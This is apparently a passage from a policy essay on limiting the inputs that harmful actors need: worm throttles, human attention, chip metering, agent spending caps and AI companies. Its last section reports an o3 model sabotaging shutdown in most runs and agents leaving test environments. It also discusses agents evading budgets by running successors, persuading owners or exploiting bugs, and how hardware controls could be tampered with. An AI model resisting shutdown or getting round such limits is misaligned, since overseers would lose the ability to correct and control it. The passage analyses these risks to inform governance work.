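If computing power belongs to too many people to count, defenders can try to limit something else an intruder needs. Williamson's *Throttling Viruses*, a 2002 paper from Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, suggested limiting how quickly a computer can contact machines it hasn't contacted recently. An infected computer contacts as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while an ordinary one mostly returns to the same few.

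Twycross and Williamson (2003) built and tested the idea in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*. Their program keeps a list of the last five machines a computer contacted. Connections to these go through at once, while any others wait in a queue, from which the program releases about one a second. If the queue reaches 100, the program blocks all further connections, because normal use rarely queues more than a handful.

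The rate of contacting new machines is a good input to limit because ordinary users need little of it. They often contact no more than one new machine a second, whereas each copy of Slammer averaged about 4,000 messages a second. The throttle's mistakes also do little harm, because it delays an honest connection by a second or so instead of refusing it. The researchers who tried it on their own computers reported no problems.

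In the laboratory, the throttle stopped Slammer in 0.02 seconds, before any messages got out. It took 0.25 seconds to stop Nimda, another real worm, and about five seconds to stop a test worm that tried only 20 connections a second. A worm slow enough to stay under the limit would never fill the queue, but it would also spread slowly. If each copy of Slammer had sent one message a second instead of 4,000, the number of infected machines would have doubled about every nine and a half hours. Reaching 75,000 machines would have taken more than six days instead of a few minutes, giving people time to respond.

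The throttle has to be on most of the borrowed machines, though. Twycross and Williamson released Nimda on a closed network of 16 computers. Without throttles, it infected all of them in just over 20 minutes. Throttling a quarter or half of the computers changed that time only slightly. With three-quarters throttled, Nimda reached about half the network in the same time and still had not infected every machine after 70 minutes. With all 16 throttled, it didn't spread at all.

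The throttle stops a worm from leaving a computer but not from entering it, so most of the benefit goes to other people. Few owners would go to much trouble for that, and a few volunteers would achieve little. Wide use would probably require software makers to install the throttle by default, or network operators to run it on equipment that many computers share. Someone who takes over a single computer also can't switch off a throttle that runs on shared equipment.

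A throttle would be much less useful against an AI model that breaks into one company. The Last Ones has about 20 machines, so an intruder limited to one new connection a second could contact them all in about 20 seconds. GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed 15 hours for Zero Energy, and it presumably spent most of that time working out what to do, which a throttle would not slow down.

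## Human attention: AI-made music and a false news report

A song or a news report has no effect on people until somebody notices it. Attention is a rival input, since an hour spent listening to one recording can't be spent on another. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in a 1971 essay on organisations that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", because information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. The blog Conversable Economist (2015) reprints much of the essay.

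Simon also pointed out that the recipients of information together spend more time on it than its producers do. Suppose a journalist spends 20 hours on an article and 100,000 people read it for five minutes each. The readers together spend more than 8,300 hours, over 400 times as long as the journalist. If an AI model wrote the article in a second, the total time spent writing and reading it would fall by only about 0.25%. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) repeats Simon's example of a foreign office whose teleprinters fell behind whenever there was a lot of news. The office bought much faster printers, but apparently nobody asked whether the minister and officials could read the extra pages.

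Attention looks like a good input for the capping argument in one respect, because every message to people needs some and AI can't add to the 24 hours in a day. But the effect of an hour's attention depends heavily on whose attention it is, whereas an hour on a chip does the same amount of computing whoever rents it.

### AI-made music on Deezer

According to Deezer's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), the music streaming service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which on peak days is more than half of all uploads. If each track lasts three minutes, playing one day's tracks without a break would take more than six months. Yet such tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer.

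Many of those streams had no human listener. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning somebody had manipulated the count, for example with programs that play tracks automatically. If that proportion held in 2026, genuine plays of AI music could be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

AI music makes up half of uploads but 1–3% of streams, a comparison that somewhat exaggerates how badly it does. Uploads are all new, while streams include decades of popular songs. Most new tracks by unknown human musicians probably get few plays too. A fairer test would compare genuine plays of new AI tracks with those of new human ones.

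The fraud is itself a problem for the capping argument. Streaming services pay musicians according to how often people play their music, so they use stream counts to measure attention. A program that plays three-minute tracks around the clock adds 480 streams a day from a single account, without using any human attention. Having thousands of tracks probably helps, because a fraudster can spread the plays so thinly that no single track looks suspicious. Deezer withholds royalties for the manipulated streams it detects, but any it misses take money from real musicians, so AI music can do financial harm even if no one listens to it.

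### Scarce time and Deezer's filter

Deezer also removes every track that its software identifies as AI-generated from its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. It removed more than 42 million such tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. Their low share of streams is therefore partly a result of this policy.

People have limited time to listen to music, but that doesn't limit the share of their listening that goes to AI music. Someone who listens for 20 hours a week could spend none of that time on AI music or all of it. If every streaming service recommended AI tracks as readily as human ones, human musicians might lose a large part of their audience even if total listening time hardly changed.

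In October 2026, more than 53,000 people joined Deezer from other services, and nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists (Wendel 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). They may not have listened to much AI music, since one track among thousands is enough to count, but the figure suggests that it reaches a lot of people when a service doesn't filter it as Deezer does.

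Most people who had AI-made music in their playlists probably didn't know it. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74% of those who used streaming services thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. If Deezer's new subscribers are typical, at most 43% of users had no such music, so at least 31% were mistaken. In an earlier survey for Deezer, 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human song. Unless a service labels AI music, people who can't hear the difference can't easily choose how much time they spend listening to it.

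Deezer has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells its detection software to other companies. Its figures also leave out any AI tracks that the software misses, so the true share of streams may be higher.

### Comments, planted articles and forged documents

Political propagandists face the same shortage of attention. In 2024 Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said that AI helped them write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). Someone still has to put the material in front of people in a way that seems credible.

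On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. OpenAI rated how far they spread on a scale from 1 to 6. The ratings below come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

| Method | Result | Rating |
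| --- | --- | --- |
| Iranian batches of comments on social media | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |
| Iranian articles under the names of seven invented journalists | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Russian front organisation, forged documents and false stories | Fact-checks, official denials and a politician's response | 5 |

The two Iranian methods are useful to compare because the same operators used the same AI tools for both. The comments had to attract readers one at a time, while an article needed the attention of one editor to gain access to an outlet's audience. One of these outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*), though only some of them will have seen any given article.

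AI seems to have helped the Iranian operators get past the editors. In NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, thinks an Iranian operation would have found it much harder a few years ago to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. But one of the invented journalists posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can publish without staff checking the post first.

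The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. In another case, the operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and emailed schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. After a Polish report about it, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

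OpenAI warns that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. In August 2026 it described another Russian campaign. This one had a website of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia, but OpenAI judged that it had reached relatively few people. Across the 30 influence campaigns OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. OpenAI can count only the campaigns it catches, which may differ from the rest.

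A message can also reach people without persuading them. An official denial shows that a false claim got an official's attention, but the public may never have believed it. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity of foreign propaganda and improve its quality, but considers the effect on public opinion an open question.

### The false report of April 2013

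On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, and posted a false report. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, an academic article, quotes it: "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured". The 71-character message appeared at 1:07 p.m. Washington time, according to the public broadcaster KQED, and share prices began to plunge almost immediately.

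Stock prices fell for about three minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost 143.5 points, or 0.98%. The companies in the broader S&P 500 index lost $136.5 billion in market value, according to Reuters data in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. AP staff disclosed the breach within ten minutes. Twitter suspended AP's account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013).

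This took very little human attention. AP had nearly 2 million followers on Twitter. If every one of them had spent four seconds reading the message, the total would have been about 2,200 hours, roughly a quarter of the reading time for the article in the earlier example. Only a fraction of them can have seen it before prices reached their lowest point.

The $136.5 billion figure overstates the harm because prices recovered within minutes. Investors who kept their shares lost nothing. Those who sold near the bottom lost money, but the buyers gained when prices recovered. A false report that took longer to disprove could have done more lasting damage, since more people would have had time to act on it.

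Part of the market's reaction was probably automatic. Some firms use software to search social media for news that traders can use. Carrier Management (2013), a trade publication, called the false report these firms' biggest test yet and noted that their clients often put speed first. If the report had been true, clients of a firm that stopped to check it would have received the news after other traders. But nobody outside these firms can say how much of the fall came from programs and how much from frightened people. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* cautions that the speed of events and the secrecy of trading software make the causes hard to establish.

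A true report had a similar effect two years later. On 28 April 2015 Selerity, a firm that analyses news and other media, tweeted Twitter's financial results before their official release. Twitter's shares plunged six seconds later, which analysts attributed to high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell extremely quickly (Karppi, 2015, *Humans are losing the battle against social media algorithms*). A person can read a tweet in six seconds but hardly has time to think about it.

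The political scientist Karl Deutsch spoke at the same session as Simon in 1971. As Caulfield summarises his definition, attention includes noticing something, following it, interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying that out and learning from the result. People have to fit all of this into a limited day. A trading program can go from noticing to selling in a fraction of a second, and its owner can run many copies. The argument that attention is scarce assumes a person has to take part, and programs that act on the news remove that limit. The first of the four conditions is that the scarce input has no cheap substitute, and here the programs are a cheap substitute for human attention.

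The hackers also relied on AP's reputation. The same 71 characters from an unknown account would probably have had no effect. A stolen reputation, unlike a hacked computer, can't be used for long, because readers trust a news agency less after it has published a hoax. But the hackers needed it for only three minutes. The most direct remedy was to protect the account, and security experts had urged Twitter for years to offer a second identity check at login.

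### Persuasion by conversation

Changing someone's political opinion usually takes longer than alarming a trader. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three experiments in which 19 AI models tried to persuade 76,977 participants in Britain through conversations about 707 political issues. The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared the results with a control group's.

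A typical conversation lasted about nine minutes and moved people roughly 10 points toward the model's position. In the experiment that tested whether the effect lasted, 36% to 42% of it remained a month later. The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive, depending on the model, than a written message of about 200 words, so the message alone must have moved people about 7 points.

| Form of persuasion | Attention | Effect | Effect per minute |
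| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation, measured at once | 9 minutes | 10 points | 1.1 points |
| Conversation, measured after a month | 9 minutes | about 4 points | 0.4 to 0.5 points |
| Written message, measured at once | about 50 seconds | about 7 points | about 8 points |

The time for the written message assumes a reading speed of 240 words a minute, so the last figure is rough. Still, the first minute of attention seems to produce most of the effect. The other eight minutes of a conversation add only about 3 points, or less than half a point per minute. Even if a government could limit AI persuasion to one minute per person on each issue, it would remove only about a third of the immediate effect.

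Better information also makes models more persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. The same methods made the models' claims less accurate. This improvement must have a limit, if only because nobody can move past the end of a 100-point scale, but the experiments don't show how close the models are to it.

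People who report a new opinion on a survey may not act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested this by asking people, after a conversation with an AI model, whether they wanted to sign a petition, and counting only those who completed every step. The conversations had a sizable effect on such actions too. But signing a petition takes much less effort than campaigning or changing one's vote.

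A conversation used to need two people's attention, and AI replaces only one of them. Human canvassers would need 150,000 hours to hold a million nine-minute conversations, which is a year's work for 75 full-time employees. Copies of a model can hold those conversations at the same time, but the voters would still have to spend 150,000 hours. The researchers had recruited people who were willing to talk, but a propagandist with an unknown chatbot would struggle to get nine minutes from most voters, just as few people looked at the Iranian comments.

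The owner of a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, because they use it for other reasons. In Wendel's survey, a quarter of respondents used AI every day and nearly half used it at least weekly. A company that wanted to shift its users' opinions could do so in conversations they had started themselves, and so could an intruder who had secretly changed its model's instructions.

### Whether anyone can meter attention

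These cases differ so much because a minute of attention has such different effects. Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the minutes that each person or program gives a message, and p₁, p₂ and so on the effect of each of those minutes. The total effect is

a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + a₃p₃ + …

As with other inputs, the ceiling is the cap multiplied by the highest yield, here the largest p, so it depends heavily on who sees the message. Suppose, using invented figures, that a minute of attention moves $1 in the stock market when it comes from an ordinary reader and $10 million when it comes from a large trading firm. A cap of 1,000 minutes would limit the effect to $1,000 if only ordinary readers saw the message, and to $10 billion if only such firms did.

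Total attention matters most when everyone's minutes count about equally. This is roughly true of music, where each play earns a small royalty, and of elections, where each voter has one vote. Financial panics and diplomatic incidents depend instead on whether a message reaches the few people or programs able to act on it.

Total human attention can be partly measured. Simon suggested time as the unit of attention, according to an article by the bank UBS, and online services already record how long people watch or listen. But each service has data only on its own users, and programs can imitate people, as they did in the fraud on Deezer. A government quota on what people may read would also be censorship. Services can redirect attention more easily than they can ration it, and Deezer redirects it by leaving AI tracks out of its recommendations.

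The attention of the few is even harder to measure, because it may last only seconds and nobody knows in advance whose attention will matter. No one watching a school in Lima would have thought to monitor a Polish politician. A limit works better on the action that follows. Simon's father had a rule, "Never sign in the presence of a salesman", which gives the buyer time to find the flaw in the argument. An editor who telephones a supposed author before publishing follows a similar rule. If a trading program had been set to wait ten minutes in 2013, the news that AP's account had been hacked would have come out before it traded.

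Traders have a strong reason not to wait, because most breaking news from a reputable agency is true and the first to act on it makes the most money. A delay would therefore have to apply to everyone, and stock exchanges are the natural place to impose it. American exchanges already halt all trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, but the false report moved the index by only about 1%. A threshold low enough to be triggered by a move that small would also halt trading on many ordinary days.

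## Metered chips and capped accounts for AI agents

A trading halt stops everyone who trades, whatever software they use. A limit could instead apply to the AI system itself, through the chips that run it or the account it spends from. This limit would apply whatever task the system was working on, but it would cover only operations on those chips or dollars spent from that account.

### Chips that count their own work

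Cloud companies already record how many chips their customers use for AI computing and for how long, because they bill for that use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as ready for regulators to use. But each company has records only of its own customers, and nobody bills developers for using chips they own. A counter inside each chip would record those developers' use too.

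Nvidia's H100 chip has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and power. They are meant for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's built-in software, so they would be poor evidence against an owner who wanted to cheat.

Other proposals would make the chip stop without a valid licence. A design by James Petrie spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls an essential piece of circuitry and holds a usage allowance that shrinks with every computation. To refill the allowance, the owner needs a licence signed with the regulator's secret key. When the allowance reaches zero, the block cuts off its piece of circuitry and the chip stops working properly. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* doubts that blocks this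 small leave enough room for defences against a skilled attacker who has the chip in a laboratory.

A milder version, called offline licensing, would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. But 10,000 unlicensed H100s would still do the work of 100 licensed ones, enough to complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in under ten months.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would do all the checking inside a sealed enclosure, where a second chip, the guarantee processor, would sit beside the AI chip and monitor everything going in or out. If sensors detected someone opening the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable itself by burning out tiny fuses. Because the guarantee processor would have access to the data as well as the amount of computation, it could enforce rules about both what the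 AI chip runs and how much.

Rival governments would have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each of two rival blocs could supply its own guarantee processor. The device would lock whenever the two disagreed, so a secret flaw in one would not be enough to cheat. They also suggest that inspectors thoroughly test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If somebody slipped 1,000 sabotaged devices into production, the chance of at least one ending up in the sample would be

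1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Sampling works fairly well against someone who needs thousands of chips to train a model in secret, but it has only a 0.1% chance of catching a single sabotaged device. Aarne and Petrie point out that one compromised device may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system. They also expect malicious users could still get small amounts of computing from chips without the device. They think the system could govern the most powerful models anyway, which is plausible only as long as those models stay inside it.

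Most of this hardware exists only on paper. The table gives the ratings in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

| Meter or control | Position in April 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Cloud companies' usage records | In use |
| Operation counters on AI chips | In use for debugging, with little protection against the owner |
| Certified reports of what a chip is running | Available on the H100 for single chips, but not for the large groups that train leading models |
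| Tamper-resistant operation counters | Designed, with no working prototype |
| Licences that stop or slow a chip | Designed, with no working prototype |
| Guarantee processors | Designed, with no working prototype |
| Training runs that start only when several governments approve | A concept without a detailed design |

The paper cites one estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such counters, and that enough of the new chips would be in use another 4 years after that. If work began now, the counters would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling tenfold a year, it would have fallen about 300,000-fold by the earlier date, and the counters would have to detect training runs far smaller than today's.

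### Provably compliant hardware

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want hardware to be not only tamper-resistant but provably compliant, which they define as provably meeting a precise mathematical specification. Their examples include a plane that will not fly into buildings and a graphics processor that will not run any program without a proof that the program obeys the rules.

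The scheme depends on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. An AI system could write both the program and the proof, and a short checker written by people would verify every step. The AI couldn't prove something false, however intelligent it was, so people would need to understand the specification and the checker, but not the AI system or the proof. One existing checker for mathematical proofs is only 300 lines long.

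One of their examples is a meter, which they call "throttled AI". A chip would need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep running, and a regulator would issue the tokens to approved projects. If each token allowed 10¹⁸ operations and a project received 1,000 tokens, its chips could do at most 10²¹ operations. If the tokens expired quickly, the regulator could also stop the chips by issuing no more.

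A proof about hardware, however, applies to a mathematical description of a chip, while the physical chip can be heated, cut open or replaced with a lookalike. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, and their open problems include measuring how far a real device can depart from its description and proving that its sensors would detect every physically possible attack. AI systems have since become much better at finding proofs, as the two expected, but that doesn't supply the missing knowledge of how real devices behave. Aarne and Petrie judge that a chip's software and logical design suit this kind of proof much better than its physical defences do.

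Besides limits that only require counting, Tegmark and Omohundro propose that DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories should operate only after receiving a proof of safety, so that a terrorist with an AI-designed virus would be blocked at every stage. But "no more than 10²¹ operations" is far easier to specify than "safe for humans", which for a virus would require an accurate mathematical model of its effects on the body. They say that provable safety can start with easy specifications, such as keeping intruders out of a computer. That is a good reason to begin, but the specifications that are easiest to write have the least to do with harm.

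### Companies run by AI agents

An AI agent needs chips to run on and money to pay for them, or at least someone who will pay. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. An A-corp could hold money and computing power, sign contracts and be sued in its own name.

The three legal scholars and philosophers start from the problem that AI agents are hard to identify. An agent can copy itself, share a job among dozens of other models and disappear when the job is done, so a court may have no way to tell which AI caused some harm. With an A-corp, the court wouldn't need to know which AI was responsible, because every action would carry the company's digital signature and the law would treat it as the company's action. A public registry would connect the company to its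 human owners.

The agent in charge would hold a master key and could issue limited permissions, called tokens, to other agents. In one example, a token lets an agent make purchases of up to $100. The seller's software would check each purchase against the token's limits and reject any that exceeded them.

Arbel and colleagues base the proposal on what they call the resource constraint thesis, which holds that an agent needs resources to achieve any goal and can't even run without computing power. If a court can confiscate the company's assets, an agent that pursues its goal competently has a reason to obey the law, whether or not it has any feelings about punishment.

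The registry doesn't exist yet, but websites and office software already use the necessary cryptography. Arbel and colleagues think governments would eventually have to make A-corps compulsory for agents that deal with the public. Otherwise an agent could lie about its identity, and some businesses would prefer not to ask. An accident victim, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, has no chance to ask.

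The proposal doesn't limit how rich an A-corp can become, so any cap would have to come from its owner or the law. A low cap would weaken the threat of confiscation, because a company with $100 can lose only $100, however much harm it does. Its owner might owe more under existing law, for instance if the owner gave the company too little money to cover its risks. But Arbel and colleagues want to act on agents directly because owners can't supervise everything their agents do.

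In the article's opening story, set in 2030, a man asks an AI agent to speed up his internet connection, and the agents it recruits route his traffic through nearby networks, including a defence contractor's. A spending limit wouldn't have prevented this, because using those networks costs him nothing. An A-corp would help the police find out who was responsible, but only afterwards.

Arbel and colleagues also argue that a stolen copy of an AI model would be fairly harmless without an A-corp, because sellers of computing power would prefer registered customers. This is reasonable if the copy has to buy its computing power, but it doesn't apply to a copy that runs on hacked machines or a volunteer's computer.

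### Spending limits in use

Companies have already built spending limits for AI agents without waiting for a new kind of legal entity. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a user sign an instruction in advance that sets a price limit and other conditions for an agent's purchase. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released a rival system the same month. In that system, an agent pays with a token that works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and for a limited time.

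These limits protect the user's money well. If an agent with a $100 token misunderstands its task or falls for a fraud, the user loses at most $100 through that token. The limits were not designed to restrict what an agent does without paying, such as sending emails, posting messages or using free services.

### What a proof about a meter would establish

The central rule of a spending meter is simple enough to prove in a few lines. Let N be the limit, S the total spent so far and c the cost of the next action. The meter allows the action only if

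S + c ≤ N.

S starts at zero, and each permitted action leaves it at or below N. So S never exceeds N, however many actions the agent takes and however clever it is. The same proof works for operations on a chip and gas on Ethereum.

A real meter must also check the balance and deduct the cost in a single step. Otherwise an agent with $100 could send two $60 orders at once, both could pass the check before the meter deducted either, and the agent would spend $120. The meter must count the full cost of each action, including any debt. An agent that signs a $10,000 contract with a $50 deposit has committed much more than $50. And if a user can open ten accounts, the real limit is ten times the limit on each account. Engineers can handle all these problems, and a good proof would cover them.

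The result would be a guarantee that a particular run used no more than N operations or dollars from the metered supply, but not a guarantee about the run's effects. Suppose an agent with a proved limit of $100 spends $5 on computing to work out a harmful design, then posts it on a free website. A thousand people could each spend $500 of their own money building it, and the agent would still be within its limit.

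| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's limit | $100 |
| Spending recorded by the meter | $5 |
| Spending by the people who build the design | $500,000 |

The meter has worked correctly, and the agent still has $95. A $10 limit would not have stopped it. A limit below $5 would have, but it would also have stopped every harmless job that costs as much.

To get from the proved cap to a limit on harm, we also need limits on the yield and on borrowed inputs. Let p be the most harm that any dollar can do, and let B be the most that other people's resources can add, in dollars. Then

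harm ≤ p × (N + B).

In the harmful-design example, B is at least $500,000 and nobody knows p. The proof establishes N but not B or p, which depend on the state of technology and on other people's decisions.

One could try to close the gap by checking what the agent publishes. Like the screening of DNA orders, that would be a rule about content, and it would have the same difficulty recognising new threats. Tegmark and Omohundro would also put checks in the machines that others would use to build the design. This would reduce B only to the extent that builders could not get older machines without the checks.

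### Limiting resources or limiting goals

So far we have assumed that the agent stays within its budget. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, also worry about an agent that looks for ways around the budget. They disagree about whether it is better to limit such an agent's resources or its goals.

*The advantage of not being open-ended*, a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, recommends giving capable programs a fixed budget. A capable program told to improve a chess program as much as possible may spend most of its effort on improving itself first, and nobody can predict how far it will go. Under the post's proposal, the program gets 10,000 processor cycles to plan how it would divide 10 million more between improving itself and improving the chess program, then waits for approval. Because the total is fixed, a weaker program or a person has a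 reasonable chance of understanding the plan.

The post compares this to a woodcutter who has ten hours to divide between sharpening an axe and felling trees. Suppose that after s hours of sharpening, the woodcutter can fell 1 + s trees an hour, for a total of (1 + s)(10 − s). The total is 10 trees with no sharpening and about 30 with 4.5 hours of it, the best choice. These figures are invented, but they show that output can triple even when the hours are strictly limited. The budget makes the decision easier to check, but the result still depends on how much sharpening can achieve.

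A commenter on the post objects that limiting an AI's resources isn't enough if its goal is open-ended. For example, there may be no upper limit to how good a chess program can be, so more resources would always help. The AI would in effect be searching for ways round the limit, such as running a successor on another computer, persuading its owner or exploiting a bug. The commenter writes that "we're just hoping that search fails", and concludes that the goal itself should need only limited resources.

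The two sides agree on more than this suggests. The post also recommends tasks with a clear finishing point, and warns that a program might use unbudgeted cycles by giving part of the work to another computer. They disagree about how much protection the budget adds once the agent is cleverer than whoever set it.

Others would limit the system's abilities in several areas at once. An AI system for designing medicines might be excellent at chemistry but know too little about politics, persuasion or computer security to get round its budget, whatever its goal. Narrow scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, already fit this description.

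Arbital's *Limited AGI*, an article in an online reference work on alignment, argues that this may be hard to extend to general systems. Such a system uses the same general ability to think about cars and planes, rather than separate modules that engineers could build to different standards. This objection is strong against today's leading models, which learn chemistry and programming from the same training. But a developer who needs only a chemistry system doesn't have to start from one of these models.

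*Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* suggests denying an AI access to its own source code, so that it would have to reinvent AI before it could build a successor. That might have helped when advanced AI was a secret, but it helps much less now that anyone, including an agent with an internet connection, can download a capable model.

Limiting the goal sounds simpler. In *Chaining the evil genie*, an AI with access to a paperclip factory aims to make exactly one paperclip. It gains nothing from making more, so it has no obvious reason to take over the world. Arbital uses "taskishness" for a stricter version, in which the AI tries to do only a bounded amount at every level of its internal organisation.

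The stricter version is needed because a modest goal can still justify unlimited effort. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that it has made the paperclip and wants to be as sure as possible. More cameras and computers might raise that to 99.9%, then 99.99%. The value of success has an upper limit, but another check could always add some certainty. A rule that 99% is good enough would remove the incentive to keep checking, as would a deadline too short for the AI to acquire and use many more resources than it already had.

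Developers also can't simply write a goal into a modern AI model. Arbel and colleagues point out that an agent's goals emerge from its training, instructions and accumulated memories, which no person fully controls. They cite a 2025 test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model, assigned only to solve some simple maths problems, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The model resisted shutdown less when the researchers reworded the instruction about it, so the result may partly reflect how the model interpreted its instructions. AI agents have also left their test environments during evaluations in 2026.

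Not every capable system will necessarily try to get round its limits. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that extra resources can become useful for many goals, but stress that this depends on the system and its constraints. An agent that can easily finish its job within its budget has little reason to look for more. Tight budgets might therefore be worse in this respect than generous ones, because an agent with a difficult task has more to gain from getting round them.

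Resource limits and goal limits can work together, since a modest goal reduces an agent's incentive to evade a meter, and a meter limits the damage if the goal is less modest than it looked. But even an agent with a perfectly bounded goal could publish the $5 design. It might do so only to answer a question, with no interest in gaining resources, and then stop. The people who built the design would be using their own money to pursue their own ambitions.
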